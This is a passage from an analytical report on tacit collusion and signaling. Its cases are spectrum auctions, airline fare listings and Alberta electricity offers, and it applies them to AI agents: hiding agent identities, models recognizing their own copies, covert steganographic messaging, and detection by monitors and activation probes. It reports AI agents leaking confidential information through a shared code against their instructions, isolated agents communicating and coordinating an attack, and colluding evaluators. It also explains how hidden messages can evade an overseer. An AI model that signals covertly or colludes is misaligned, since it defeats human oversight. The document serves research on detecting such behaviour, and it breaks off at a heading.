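An FCC menu of nine amounts, starting from the minimum, would have gone up to only 1.8 million, so Mannesmann could not have opened at 36.36 million. But it could have made the same offer by clicking on 1 million for blocks 1 to 5 and 1.1 million for the rest. With a minimum raise of 10%, T-Mobil could then have taken blocks 1 to 5 for exactly 1.1 million, matching Mannesmann's price for the other blocks more closely than in the real auction.

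The menu would have slowed the bidding. Grimm and colleagues think Mannesmann opened high partly to take the price straight to the point where the two smaller firms, E-Plus and Viag Interkom, would give up. With a menu of nine amounts, bidders would have needed six rounds to get past 40 million, even if they had always chosen the highest. The smaller firms would have had more chances to respond, although they already had plenty of unused spectrum and no great need for more.

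A menu with a single amount per block would have ruled out the two-price offer. Mannesmann could still have bid only on blocks 6 to 10. The German rules barred a bidder from increasing the number of blocks it bid on after reducing it, so this would have committed Mannesmann to taking no more than five.

Grimm and colleagues argue that the two firms did not need to collude. Suppose a sixth block is worth 60 million marks to each firm. If they bid against each other for it, the price of every block rises to 60 million, neither wants a sixth any longer, and each gets five. If they both settle for five at the start, they get the same blocks at the opening price. Each firm can see that it would gain nothing by bidding for a sixth, and knows that the other can see this too.

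They first restrict bids to evenly spaced amounts and find that the cheap even split is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. They then simplify the model to a *clock auction*, in which the auctioneer raises the price and bidders state only how many blocks they want. Here the even split at the opening price is the only equilibrium that survives if each firm allows for a small chance that the other makes a mistake. So in this model, taking away the bidders' choice of price does not remove the cheap outcome.

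The model assumes that two equally strong firms know each other's valuations and that the blocks are interchangeable. Grimm and colleagues think these assumptions were close to true in Germany, where the two firms each had about 40% of the mobile market. They were far from true in the American auctions, which offered hundreds of different licenses. A menu should help most where bidders have no obvious way to divide what is for sale and need to communicate before they can agree on a split.

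### Fields in the airlines' fare listings

U.S. airline fares are an example closer to an AI agent's fixed format. Airlines published them through a shared database, run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, in which every fare had set fields: a code, an amount, rules, routings and up to two footnotes. The footnotes could give a first ticket date, when the fare would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when sales would end. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how, in the government's view, eight airlines used these fields to negotiate prices between 1988 and 1990.

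An airline that wanted to raise fares would file the increase with a first ticket date some weeks ahead. It lost no passengers because the higher fares were not yet on sale. Rivals could agree by filing the same increase with the same date, or make a counteroffer by filing a different one. If an airline held out, the others postponed the date and kept negotiating. The government said it had found more than fifty such agreements, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that investigators estimated the total cost to passengers at up to $1.9 billion.

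In April 1989, for instance, Delta offered a discount on all its flights between Dallas and Chicago, although American Airlines had wanted the discount limited to a few flights. American matched it, but with a last ticket date only days away. American also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same last ticket date and footnote label. Delta could infer from the repeated label and date that the two routes were connected. A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their stated end date. According to the Department of Justice, some travelers then paid as much as $138 more for a round trip.

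Ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time on average, although the airlines could say that they told customers when fares would change. Travel agents' systems did not display the footnote labels at all. An operator can remove any field from a fixed format with little loss if the people it is supposed to inform cannot rely on it or cannot see it.

The airlines settled without a trial or any admission, and the settlement went through the listing field by field:

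- It banned first ticket dates completely, and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales that the airline advertised to the public or to match a rival's sale.
- It banned empty footnotes, and also footnotes that had different labels but identical contents.
- Fare codes could convey only the class of fare and its conditions, so an airline could no longer put a rival's initials in one.
- Airlines could not publish a fare intended solely to communicate their plans.

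Some of these rules are as mechanical as the FCC's menu, since a computer can reject a first ticket date or an empty footnote. But enforcing the ban on fares "intended solely to communicate" requires somebody to judge what the airline meant.

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement, while airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The timing suggests that airlines were more cautious while the government was investigating them, and that losing the fields did not restrain them for long.

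At least one airline was later accused of switching to another field to signal. In 1994 the Department of Justice had warned that airlines might start using travel dates, which set when a passenger may fly, in place of ticket dates. The Department's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004) says American published a fare with stricter advance-purchase requirements that applied only to travel after a future date. In the Department's view, the date meant little to customers but let American propose the change with much less risk of losing them. American paid $3 million to settle, days before the ten-year decree was due to expire.

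Travel dates were harder to ban outright because passengers need them. An airline has to be able to sell a winter fare in summer.

### What bidders can choose today

The FCC has since gone beyond menus in some of its auctions. In Auction 113, in June 2026, the FCC's system announced a price for each license instead of having bidders propose prices in the ordinary way, and a bidder answered with a quantity of one or zero. The price kept rising, initially by 10% a round, as long as more than one bidder wanted the license. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) reports that seven bidders won all 200 licenses for about $3.57 billion.

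The only amount bidders could still choose was their exit price, the price between the old and new ones at which they dropped out partway through a round. The FCC's procedures, in the Federal Register (2025), limited exit prices to multiples of $10 below $10,000, $100 up to $100,000, and $1,000 above that, with the stated aim of deterring "anti-competitive strategic bidding". The FCC was apparently still worried about trailing digits more than 25 years after typed bids ended.

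Rounding limits signaling better on cheap licenses than on expensive ones. If a license goes from $200,000 to $220,000 in a round, there are 21 possible exit prices, which can carry 4.4 bits. If it goes from $100 million to $110 million, there are 10,001, which can carry 13.3 bits, more than the three digits that caused the original problem. Rounding to a multiple that grew with the price would close this gap. Rivals would not see every exit price, but if a firm's exit left just one bidder, the next round started from that firm's exit price. Auction 113 also had the FCC's usual limits on information about other bidders, as the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) noted, so a rival might see a suggestive number without learning which firm had left at that price.

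The FCC has proposed a clock auction of generic blocks for its next large sale, Auction 115, with bidding to start in April 2027. Harrison's *FCC advances Upper C-band auction procedures* describes eight blocks in each of 406 areas, or 3,248 licenses. Bidders would first say how many blocks they wanted in an area, and a later phase would assign the frequencies. Picking one of 3,248 licenses can carry 11.7 bits and picking one of 406 areas can carry 8.7, so making the blocks interchangeable removes 3 bits from the choice of where to bid. The number of blocks requested, from zero to eight, can carry another 3.17 bits, the same as the old menu of nine.

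Interchangeable blocks also make the auction more like the German one. If two firms of similar strength are the only serious bidders in an area, four blocks each is an obvious split, and they can reach it without sending any message. But they would have to know that they were the only two, which is harder when the FCC withholds bidders' identities.

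## Does hiding identities stop coordination?

A bidder who wants to punish a rival has to know which licenses the rival holds. T-Mobile could retaliate against Cavalier in the AWS-1 auction because the FCC had published Cavalier's name twice, once on the bid that displaced T-Mobile in Hawaii and once on the standing high bid in Columbia, Missouri. Without the names, T-Mobile would have known only that someone had outbid it in Hawaii and would have had no reason to pick Columbia. Cavalier would have seen prices rise in both places in the same round, but could not have known that one firm had made both bids.

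Bargains also depend on knowing who the other firms are. A firm that leaves one market to a rival in return for another has to identify that rival and then check that it is keeping its side of the deal. Bajari and Yeo note that collusion in game-theoretic models often depends on the threat of retaliation against anyone who breaks the deal. That threat is weak if nobody can tell which firm broke the deal.

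Bidders' names carried nearly as much information as the digits of a typed bid. AWS-1 had 168 qualified bidders, so identifying one takes about 7.4 bits, and the FCC disclosed that information with every bid. Retaliating without it is risky. If the rival holds five of the 1,122 licenses, a bid on a license picked at random has less than a 0.5% chance of hitting one of them. A miss provokes an uninvolved firm or leaves the bidder with a license it doesn't want.

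### From full disclosure to hidden names

The FCC considered withholding bidders' names in 2006, while preparing the AWS-1 auction. Staff at the FTC (2006), a federal agency that enforces competition law, thought the balance of evidence supported the plan. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that the news agency Reuters opposed it, arguing that the market had come to depend on public information from the auctions and that withholding it would make the market less efficient and reduce public confidence.

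The FCC decided to keep bidders' names public in the AWS-1 auction only if it expected enough competition. To measure this, it would add up how much spectrum the bidders were eligible to bid for, subject to a cap, and divide the total by the amount on sale. The names would stay public if the ratio was 3 or more. It came to 3.04, so the FCC ran the auction with full disclosure. With about 1.3% less eligibility, the auction would have been anonymous and T-Mobile would not have known whom to punish. A ratio for the whole auction is also a poor guide to competition for a single license, which may have only two serious bidders.

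The FCC adopted anonymous bidding for the 700 MHz auction of 2008. After each round, it published only the standing high bid on each license. It withheld the bidders' names, all other bids and each bidder's eligibility until the auction ended.

Verizon and Google supported the FCC's anonymity rule, but MetroPCS and other bidders argued that it would hurt small firms, because these firms needed to know who else was bidding in order to reassure their lenders. A bank may worry less about a high bid if a large carrier has offered almost as much for the same license. Peter Cramton, who had helped document the code bids of 1996–97, wrote to the FCC on AT&T's behalf that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Alltel asked the FCC to at least publish changes in each bidder's eligibility after every round. That could have undone some of the anonymity, since rivals might have matched a drop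 in a firm's eligibility to the licenses where bidding had just stopped.

### Did retaliation become rarer?

Bajari and Yeo searched both auctions for retaliation, much as Cramton and Schwartz had done for the 1996–97 auction. They counted bouts, each involving one retaliating bidder, one rival, one contested license and one license used for punishment. Their loosest definition required that the rival had displaced the bidder from the contested license in the previous two rounds, and that the license used for punishment was one the rival clearly wanted and the bidder had shown no other interest in. They then added conditions one at a time.

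| Definition of a bout | AWS-1 (names public) | 700 MHz (names hidden) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three basic conditions | 317 | 275 | −13% |
| Also, only one rival and one license fit | 136 | 78 | −43% |
| Also, the bidder kept punishing while the rival kept bidding | 103 | 67 | −35% |
| Also, the bidder never returned to that license when the rival was not bidding on the contested one | 38 | 17 | −55% |

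The 275 bouts in the 700 MHz auction may be the most surprising result, because bidders there could not see whom they were bidding against. Many of these bouts must be coincidences, unless bidders had some way of guessing their rivals' identities. If so, many of the 317 in AWS-1 probably are too. This would explain why the count fell so little on the loosest definition but by more than half on the strictest, which should filter out more coincidences.

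The count fell even though the 700 MHz auction had more than twice as many bids as AWS-1, and so more chances for accidental matches. Per thousand bids, it fell from 19.6 to 7.6 on the loosest definition and from 2.3 to 0.5 on the strictest.

Bajari and Yeo still do not consider the result conclusive. They had only one auction of each kind, and the two auctions had different licenses and bidders. Both used a menu of bids, so introducing the menu cannot explain the difference, but the 700 MHz menu was much shorter. A search for retaliation would also miss firms that coordinated without punishing anyone.

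### What bidders can see now

Anonymous bidding has since become routine. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2025) set the rules for Auction 113, held in June 2026. Until bidding closed, the FCC did not disclose which licenses each firm had applied for, its deposit, its eligibility, or anything else that might identify the firm behind a bid. After each round, it published each license's price, its price for the next round, and how many bidders wanted it.

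If the published demand figures show that two firms want a license, each firm knows it has exactly one rival. One commenter, Ravnitzky, warned that bidding patterns in small markets could reveal strategies in this way, and asked the FCC to delay publishing the figures. Verizon replied that a delay would complicate the bidding software and bidders' planning. The FCC rejected the idea because Ravnitzky had offered no evidence that its existing rules had helped anyone collude.

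The FCC also offered little evidence for its own view. It called anonymity effective against retaliation and collusion and cited its notices for auctions in 2008 and 2011, though in the 2008 notice it had said only that limiting information may have overall benefits. But opposition has faded. AT&T asked the FCC to adopt the rules as proposed, and the Competitive Carriers Association, a trade group of mainly smaller carriers, saw no compelling reason for third parties to know bidders' identities during an auction.

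The FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band for Next-Generation Wireless Services* (2026) proposes the same approach for Auction 115. The FCC says all recent spectrum auctions have used it. The FCC would publish the total number of blocks that bidders want in each area. If a firm wants four of the eight blocks and sees a total of eight, it knows that others want four. But it can't tell whether one rival wants all four or four rivals want one each, so it doesn't know whether it could split the blocks evenly with a single rival.

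The FCC also prohibits firms from revealing their own identities. It warned applicants for Auction 113 not to disclose who was bidding, and not to use company names or file names that refer to licenses on offer. Anonymous bidding needs such rules because a firm that wants its rivals to recognize it may find a way to mark its bids.

### Signed offers in Alberta

The operator of Alberta's wholesale electricity market hid companies' names but published almost everything else. For each hour, generating companies offered electricity in up to seven blocks per power plant, each with a quantity and a price between $0 and $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The operator accepted the cheapest offers until they met demand. About ten minutes after each hour, it published every offer for that hour without naming the company or plant. It released the names 60 days later.

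Companies could change their prices up to two hours before the electricity was due. An offer for the hour from 5 to 6 a.m. became public at about 6:10, so it could influence rivals' offers for 9 a.m. onward. Five large companies controlled about 65% of the province's capacity in 2013, and they competed in this market every hour.

In August 2013, Alberta's Market Surveillance Administrator, which monitors competition in the electricity market, alleged that companies were "tagging" their offers with price patterns. It described ten days between August 2011 and April 2013. In its account, a company would raise the price of some of its electricity and tag the offers to show that it meant to keep the price high. Other companies could then raise their own prices without fear that the first would undercut them.

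The Administrator did not publish the patterns, so Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for them. They found that the cents in TransCanada's prices had followed a seven-day cycle since May 2010. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5% of its offers above $100 fit the cycle. The cycle stopped at about the time of the Administrator's report. Capital Power's pattern, which it used more selectively, was a run of at least four prices exactly $1 apart.

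The two digits after the decimal point in a price can carry 6.6 bits, and identifying one of five large companies takes only 2.3. A company could therefore reveal its identity at a cost of less than a dollar per megawatt-hour. The FCC's menus had closed this kind of gap a decade before it introduced anonymous bidding, but Alberta hid the names and still let companies choose the digits.

### Could rivals recognize each other?

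Brown and colleagues first tested a simple rule, which was to assume that every offer above $100 that fit TransCanada's cycle came from TransCanada. A rival using this rule would have been right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the rival. Capital Power's pattern was less reliable. ATCO would have been right 80% of the time, but the other large companies only 34% to 36%, because ATCO often made similar offers itself and only ATCO could exclude those when it read the list.

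Offers can be recognizable without influencing rivals, so Brown and colleagues also examined how companies reacted. After rivals made a large change to their high-priced offers, ATCO and Capital Power were more likely to change their own four hours later, the earliest they could have used the published list. The probability rose by 2.5 percentage points for ATCO and 2.2 for Capital Power, compared with averages of 12.1% and 6.2%. This suggests that both companies used the list, but they could have done so without knowing who had made each offer. Only ATCO's reactions differed significantly depending on which rival had changed its offers, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05).

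A simple rule can find only patterns that a person has already noticed. To look for others, Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, trained a machine-learning classifier to recognize the company behind each offer. They gave it only the information a rival would have had, including three months of older offers for which the company names had become public. Before the Administrator's report, the classifier identified companies with an average accuracy of 86%.

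It relied more on the quantities than on the cents. In the version that took ATCO's point of view, shuffling the quantities at random reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points, while shuffling the cents reduced it by about 7. Some quantities probably just reflect the size of a company's power plants, so a company may be recognizable without meaning to be, and it could not hide this without changing what it sells.

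After the report, TransCanada's price endings began to look random. From ATCO's point of view, the classifier's attributions of offers to TransCanada had been right more than 80% of the time in July, but were right less than half the time in September. Its performance had improved again by November, because the training data then included examples of TransCanada's new behavior. The classifier could learn from these examples only because the operator released the names behind the offers after 60 days.

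### Were they coordinating?

The patterns could have innocent explanations. People in the industry told Brown and Eckert (*Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, 2019) that a company might mark its offers to find them quickly in the public list, or that employees might do it out of boredom. Even deliberately high prices were not evidence of collusion, because Alberta allowed a company acting alone to charge well above its costs.

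Brown and Eckert therefore asked whether companies were passing up profits they could have made by acting alone. When a company and its rivals hold back electricity to keep the price high, the company can usually increase its profit by selling more while the others continue to hold back. If it regularly declines to do so, it may have an understanding with them. For each hour, Brown and Eckert simulated 1,000 possible levels of demand and wind power, and compared a company's expected profit from its actual offers with its expected profit from other offers, assuming its rivals' offers stayed the same.

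Capital Power could have increased its expected profit by up to 18.5% in the hours when it used its pattern by lowering some of its prices. TransCanada could also have earned more by deviating. ATCO could not, so its behavior was consistent with a company pursuing its own profit.

On March 8, 2013, for example, Capital Power offered 467 megawatt-hours at $974 to $980 throughout the day. TransCanada started the day offering most of its electricity at low prices, but by early evening it had moved 320 megawatt-hours to between $835 and $950, just below Capital Power's offers. The market price reached $850 that night. TransCanada raised its prices like this on 85% of the days when Capital Power used the pattern, but it also did so on other days when supplies were tight.

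Forgone profit in the hourly market doesn't prove an agreement, because a company may keep prices high to get better terms on its longer contracts. Brown and Eckert mention this as one explanation for a similar finding in England and Wales.

There was also evidence against coordination. In a 2014 report for the system operator, the economist Frank Wolak found that the large companies' offers were consistent with each maximizing its own profit. He did not separate days with tagging from days without it. Brown and colleagues add that companies might use signals to settle on the most profitable of several outcomes in which each maximizes its own profit, which Wolak's test could not detect. Jeffrey Church, an expert for the company ENMAX, objected that the Administrator had never explained why the list made coordination more likely.

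In May 2017, the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the list. The majority found that the list had helped companies exercise market power in certain conditions, and that companies could use it for signaling. But it did not find that the evidence showed coordination in any specific instance. By then, the case was mostly about what each company could do alone with information about its rivals, and the Administrator's submission no longer mentioned tagging.

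Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas estimate how much companies' use of that information raised prices in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*. They compared actual prices from 2010 to 2015 with what prices would have been if companies had not changed their offers after seeing the last list they could use. The changes raised the average price from $56.58 to $59.06, or by 4.2% of the actual price. Two of the three worked for the Administrator, which had used an earlier version of the results in its case. Brown and colleagues also question this kind of comparison, because a company that knew it could not adjust its offers later would have made different ones initially. The system operator had thought the problem small from the start and called the long-run effect "miniscule", according to the business news site PYMNTS.

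Alberta provides good evidence that companies can recognize each other's offers on a list without names, and weaker evidence that they used this to collude. Keeping companies anonymous was also much harder there than in an FCC auction, because the same few companies made offers every hour, saw every offer, and could freely choose the cents in their prices. Two months later, they could also check their guesses about who made each offer.

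### Hiding identities from AI agents

An operator can hide AI agents' identities from one another by giving each agent a new pseudonym for every exchange, pairing agents at random, and blocking their access to records of past exchanges. The operator can still keep a full record under the agents' real names, so hiding identities need not make a later investigation harder.

Random pairing weakens threats because the injured agent may never get a chance to retaliate. Suppose two selling agents have agreed not to undercut each other. One of them can gain 10 by breaking the deal, and the other can then cost it 4 every time they meet. If they always work together, 20 more meetings could cost the cheater 80. If the system pairs 20 agents at random, the cheater should expect to meet its victim only about once in the next 20 rounds and lose about 4, so cheating pays. With new pseudonyms, the victim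 might not even recognize the cheater when they do meet. (The victim could instead punish whoever it met next. That would spread the cost of cheating around the group, but also hurt agents that had kept the deal.)

An agent's work may identify it despite a pseudonym, as the size of a power plant could in Alberta. If only one agent handles invoices, every message about an invoice comes from that agent. Writing style, the order in which an agent reports things, and the time it takes to reply may help identify the others. Agents that can see old messages with real names attached could learn to make these guesses, much as the classifier did. An operator should therefore be wary of releasing names to agents, even after a delay.

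Honest agents may also need to know whom they are dealing with, as small bidders said they did. An agent has to know whether the sender of an instruction had the authority to give it, and may want to know whether the sender of a calculation got earlier ones right. The overseer could label a sender as authorized or reliable without revealing its name. But each label narrows down which agent the sender could be, and a label that fits only one agent identifies the sender.

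### Recognizing a copy

A language model might also recognize another copy of itself, or a sibling model from the same developer, by its prose. The Alberta classifier doesn't show this, because it learned from labeled examples of prices and quantities. To judge the risk from a particular model, an operator would need to measure how often it recognizes a copy's text and how often it mistakes another model's text for its own.

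How reliably a model can identify copies of itself depends on how often it flags their messages correctly, how often it flags other models' messages by mistake, and how many copies are in the group. Suppose a model flags 70% of messages from copies and 20% of messages from other models, and one agent in ten is a copy. A flagged message then has only a 28% chance of coming from a copy, because other models send so many more of the messages. An agent that proposed a forbidden deal based on one flagged message would usually be proposing it to a different model.

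The guess improves if the model can read several messages under the same pseudonym. If it flags four in a row, the probability that they come from a copy rises to 94%, assuming its mistakes are independent. Using a new pseudonym for every message would keep the probability at 28%. Changing pseudonyms can help even against a model that is fairly good at recognizing itself, provided nothing else connects the messages. It helps less in a group with many copies. If half of the agents are copies, a single flagged message has a 78% chance of coming from one.

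Copies of a model may not need to recognize each other individually to coordinate. Identifying one agent among 20 takes 4.3 bits, but learning whether a partner is a copy takes at most 1 bit. If all 20 are copies of the same model and know it, they don't need even that bit. Shared knowledge can then replace negotiation, as Motwani and colleagues point out, even if neither agent learns the other's name.

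Hiding identities would still make it hard for one copy to single out another for punishment. But it does little against a code that every copy could decode, unless the operator also builds the group from different models. Because the messages go through unchanged, copies could still carry such a code in their choice of wording.

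## What covert signaling have AI models shown, and can it be detected?

For two copies of a model to signal covertly through their wording, one must be able to write a code and the other to read it. Experiments leave little doubt that language models can do both when told to, but there is less evidence that they do it unasked. Whether an overseer could detect the code is a separate question.

### Hiding a message on request

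Motwani and colleagues ran early tests of covert signaling in 2024. In their threat model, the overseer can read every channel between the agents, so the agents must build a hidden one from knowledge they share. The researchers divided covert signaling into separate skills and tested six models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable.

| Task for GPT-4 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding text in Base64, a standard format | 92% |
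| Agreeing with a copy on a simple code, without talking | 56% |
| Agreeing with a copy on a code written as a program | 22% |
| Agreeing with a copy on a complex code | 16% |
| Coordinating through hidden messages without the overseer noticing | 26% |

GPT-4 could encrypt text with a shared key only when it had a tool for running programs. Motwani and colleagues concluded that models at the time could not use the more advanced methods of hiding messages, and that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk. They also warned that these skills had improved sharply with GPT-4, and that further progress might help colluding agents more than it helped an equally capable overseer.

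In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave the sender and receiver the same encoding rule, so the two did not have to agree on a code themselves. The sender had to answer an everyday request, such as one for travel advice, and hide a short message in the reply for the receiver to recover. Three smaller models (Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash) each wrote 400 replies under each of six rules, 7,200 in all.

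The three models differed widely in ability. When a rule fixed where each letter of the message had to go, Gemini placed every letter correctly in 338 of 400 replies and Claude in 262. GPT did so in only 17, mostly because its replies were too short to hold the message. The gap was even wider when all three tried to read the same 158 texts. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of these texts itself, so some of its advantage may come from reading its own style.

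A low score can also mean that the model needs better instructions. On another set of 72 texts, Claude recovered five messages at first and 57 after Tailor and colleagues explained how to extract the hidden symbols. GPT improved from 16 to 30. An evaluation that reports only whether the message got through doesn't show whether the sender or the receiver failed. In 168 cases, the receiver failed to recover a message that a checking program found in the text.

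In 706 replies, nearly all of them Gemini's, the message was in a pattern that the rule had not specified. Under one rule, Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 replies, although the program's original checks had found nothing in any of them. Even an overseer who knew the rule could have missed these messages.

Gemini also seemed to correct errors. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Its answers therefore depended on the text, but it probably corrected a single wrong letter as a spelling mistake. An overseer who changes a few letters may do very little to stop a receiver like this from recovering the message.

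### Collusion nobody asked for

Motwani and colleagues also gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies, told it not to share any of it, and said that an overseer was watching. GPT-4 refused to advise a user about specific companies. The researchers then supplied background knowledge that GPT-4 and the user shared but the overseer supposedly lacked. GPT-4 used this knowledge as a code to pass on the information, although its instructions still forbade this. However, it did not have to come up with the material for the code itself.

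Dineen and colleagues found that some, but not all, pairs of newer models that started without a code came to attach private meanings to ordinary messages as they worked together.

Training can have a similar effect. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a small model that was trained to solve problems under a filter and learned to replace banned characters with others that look almost the same. This got text past the filter but did not pass a secret to another agent.

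The agents on the unsanctioned message board that METR investigated coordinated without being asked to. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026. About 700 of them then coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But these agents had their own channel, so they did not need to hide anything in approved messages.

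Agents may also collude without writing anything that reveals it. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues had two agents judge each other's work. A fault in the set-up kept the agents from sending enough information for a proper check, so an honest agent should have withheld approval. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. Another model read the agents' stated reasons and found explicit coordination in only two of those 229 rounds. The researchers do not know how many of the others were deliberate and how many were poor judgment. They also cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which badly specified training rewards produced simple hidden messages that nobody had asked for.

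### What reading the text can reveal

To detect a hidden message, an overseer has to distinguish what an agent writes when it has something to hide from what it writes when it doesn't. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, measured how far apart the two are. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest agent sends message x, and Q(x) the probability that an agent with something to hide sends it. The difference between them, known as the relative entropy, is

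D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible messages. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent can report a finished task with any one of eight equally suitable sentences, and an honest agent uses one favorite half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining seven. A colluding agent that uses all eight equally often can send 3 bits per report, but it uses the honest agent's favorite only one time in eight. For these two agents, D is about 0.6 bits.

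The overseer learns little from a single report, because even the honest agent avoids its favorite sentence half the time. With twenty reports, if the overseer flags any agent that used the favorite sentence four times or fewer, it catches the colluding agent about 90% of the time and wrongly flags the honest one about 0.6% of the time. Cachin shows that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing the hidden messages shrinks exponentially with the number of independent messages, at a rate set by D.

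The colluding agent can avoid this by using each sentence exactly as often as an honest agent would. It can then send at most 2.4 bits per report instead of 3, but D falls to zero. Cachin calls such a scheme *perfectly secure*, because an overseer who reads the messages can do no better than one who guesses without reading them. Collecting more reports doesn't help. A more intelligent overseer doesn't help either, because no way of processing the text can increase D.

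Imperfectly hidden messages can also escape detection. Cachin proved that an overseer who never accuses an honest agent will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ, where D is the relative entropy, in bits, between the distributions of ordinary messages and messages with hidden content. If D is 0.1, the overseer will miss at least 93% of hidden messages on average.

### How realistic is perfect hiding?

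In Cachin's model, the two agents share a secret key, everyone knows exactly how probable each ordinary message is, and the overseer only reads the messages. Cachin warned that assuming these probabilities are known could make the result meaningless in practice. If ordinary messages were strings of random bits, encrypted text would be perfectly hidden among them, but "no warden would allow the prisoners" to send random bits.

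Language models make this assumption more plausible. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, whereas a person can't say how likely they were to write a particular sentence. Software with access to those probabilities can produce text that carries a message and still follows them exactly. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the condition under which a perfectly secure scheme carries as much information as possible.

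However, a model does not normally see its own probabilities, and GPT-4 could imitate them only in toy examples. By June 2026, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues had concluded in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that, for agents with suitable tools, the main obstacle had become agreeing on a compatible scheme of this kind without prior contact, rather than building one.

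The shared secret is a stronger assumption. Two copies of a model have much in common, but an overseer who runs a third copy has the same information and might work out the same code. To share a real secret, the agents need something like an earlier private conversation or a file the overseer has not seen. Motwani and colleagues note that public-key cryptography can replace a shared secret if the overseer's computing power is limited. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that no secret is needed for sources of text in which each letter depends only on a fixed number of letters before it. That method would be hard to apply to a language model's prose, which depends on a much longer context.

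Cachin's overseer also knows exactly how an honest agent writes. A real overseer has to estimate this for each task, often without seeing everything the agent saw, so agents may escape detection even when their hiding is far from perfect.

Detection software faces the same difficulty. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) notes that a detector's accuracy depends on the texts and hiding methods it was trained on, and can drop when these change. Programs that distinguish human from machine writing do not solve the problem either, because the same model writes both the ordinary and the message-carrying text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, and reports a shift toward methods with a mathematical proof of security. These proofs cover only the text, so a model's internal workings might still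 reveal that it is hiding a message.

### Looking inside the models

As a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property of the model from its activations. Rose and colleagues trained probes to detect collusion.

Rose and colleagues wrote 50 cases in which a committee makes a decision, in fields from medicine to auditing. In one, four agents decide which of two patients should get a liver. Two of the agents have secret instructions to push for the patient with the weaker claim, and they plan their approach in private before the discussion. The researchers also ran each case with four honest agents. They kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination. They trained the probe on these runs to score individual agents, then tried five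 ways of combining information from the whole group. One took the highest score, and another measured how similarly the agents represented the same conversation.

They then tested the methods on blackjack, which they had not used in training. In 20 games, one player counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The two invented a new code in private before each game, and two honest agents played alongside them. Another 20 games had no colluders.

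An overseer who only read the table talk would have struggled to tell colluding games from honest ones. Oxford Engineering reports that Claude Sonnet 5, asked to look for suspicious behavior, flagged every game, including the honest ones. With examples from the committee discussions, a Claude Sonnet model caught 11 of the 20 colluding games. The codes were therefore not perfectly secure, but language models could separate colluding games from honest ones only if they had seen a few examples of this type of code.

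The probes did much better. The table gives their scores as AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen colluding run higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column averages the scores over other new scenarios, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation.

| Model | Blackjack, best method | Blackjack, worst method | Other scenarios, best method |
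|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The best detection method for blackjack varied by model. Measuring how similarly the agents represented the conversation scored 0.99 on GPT-OSS, where the other four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.77, but it was the worst method on DeepSeek. An operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work, so the column of best results overstates how well detection would work in practice.

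AUROC is also a poor guide to how a detector would do in daily use, when false alarms have to be rare. On the other scenarios, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of colluding runs when set to flag 1% of honest ones. If one run in a thousand involved collusion, then out of 100,000 runs this detector would flag 38 of the 100 colluding ones and 999 honest ones, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

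Detection was harder in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, blackjack detection remained almost perfect, but no method scored above 0.64 on the other scenarios. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated lowered the best average score across all the new scenarios only from 0.89 to 0.83.

The methods did not transfer well to collusion that nobody had requested. In the experiment where agents judged each other's work, the best method scored 0.73 and three of the five did no better than chance.

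### Did the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude?

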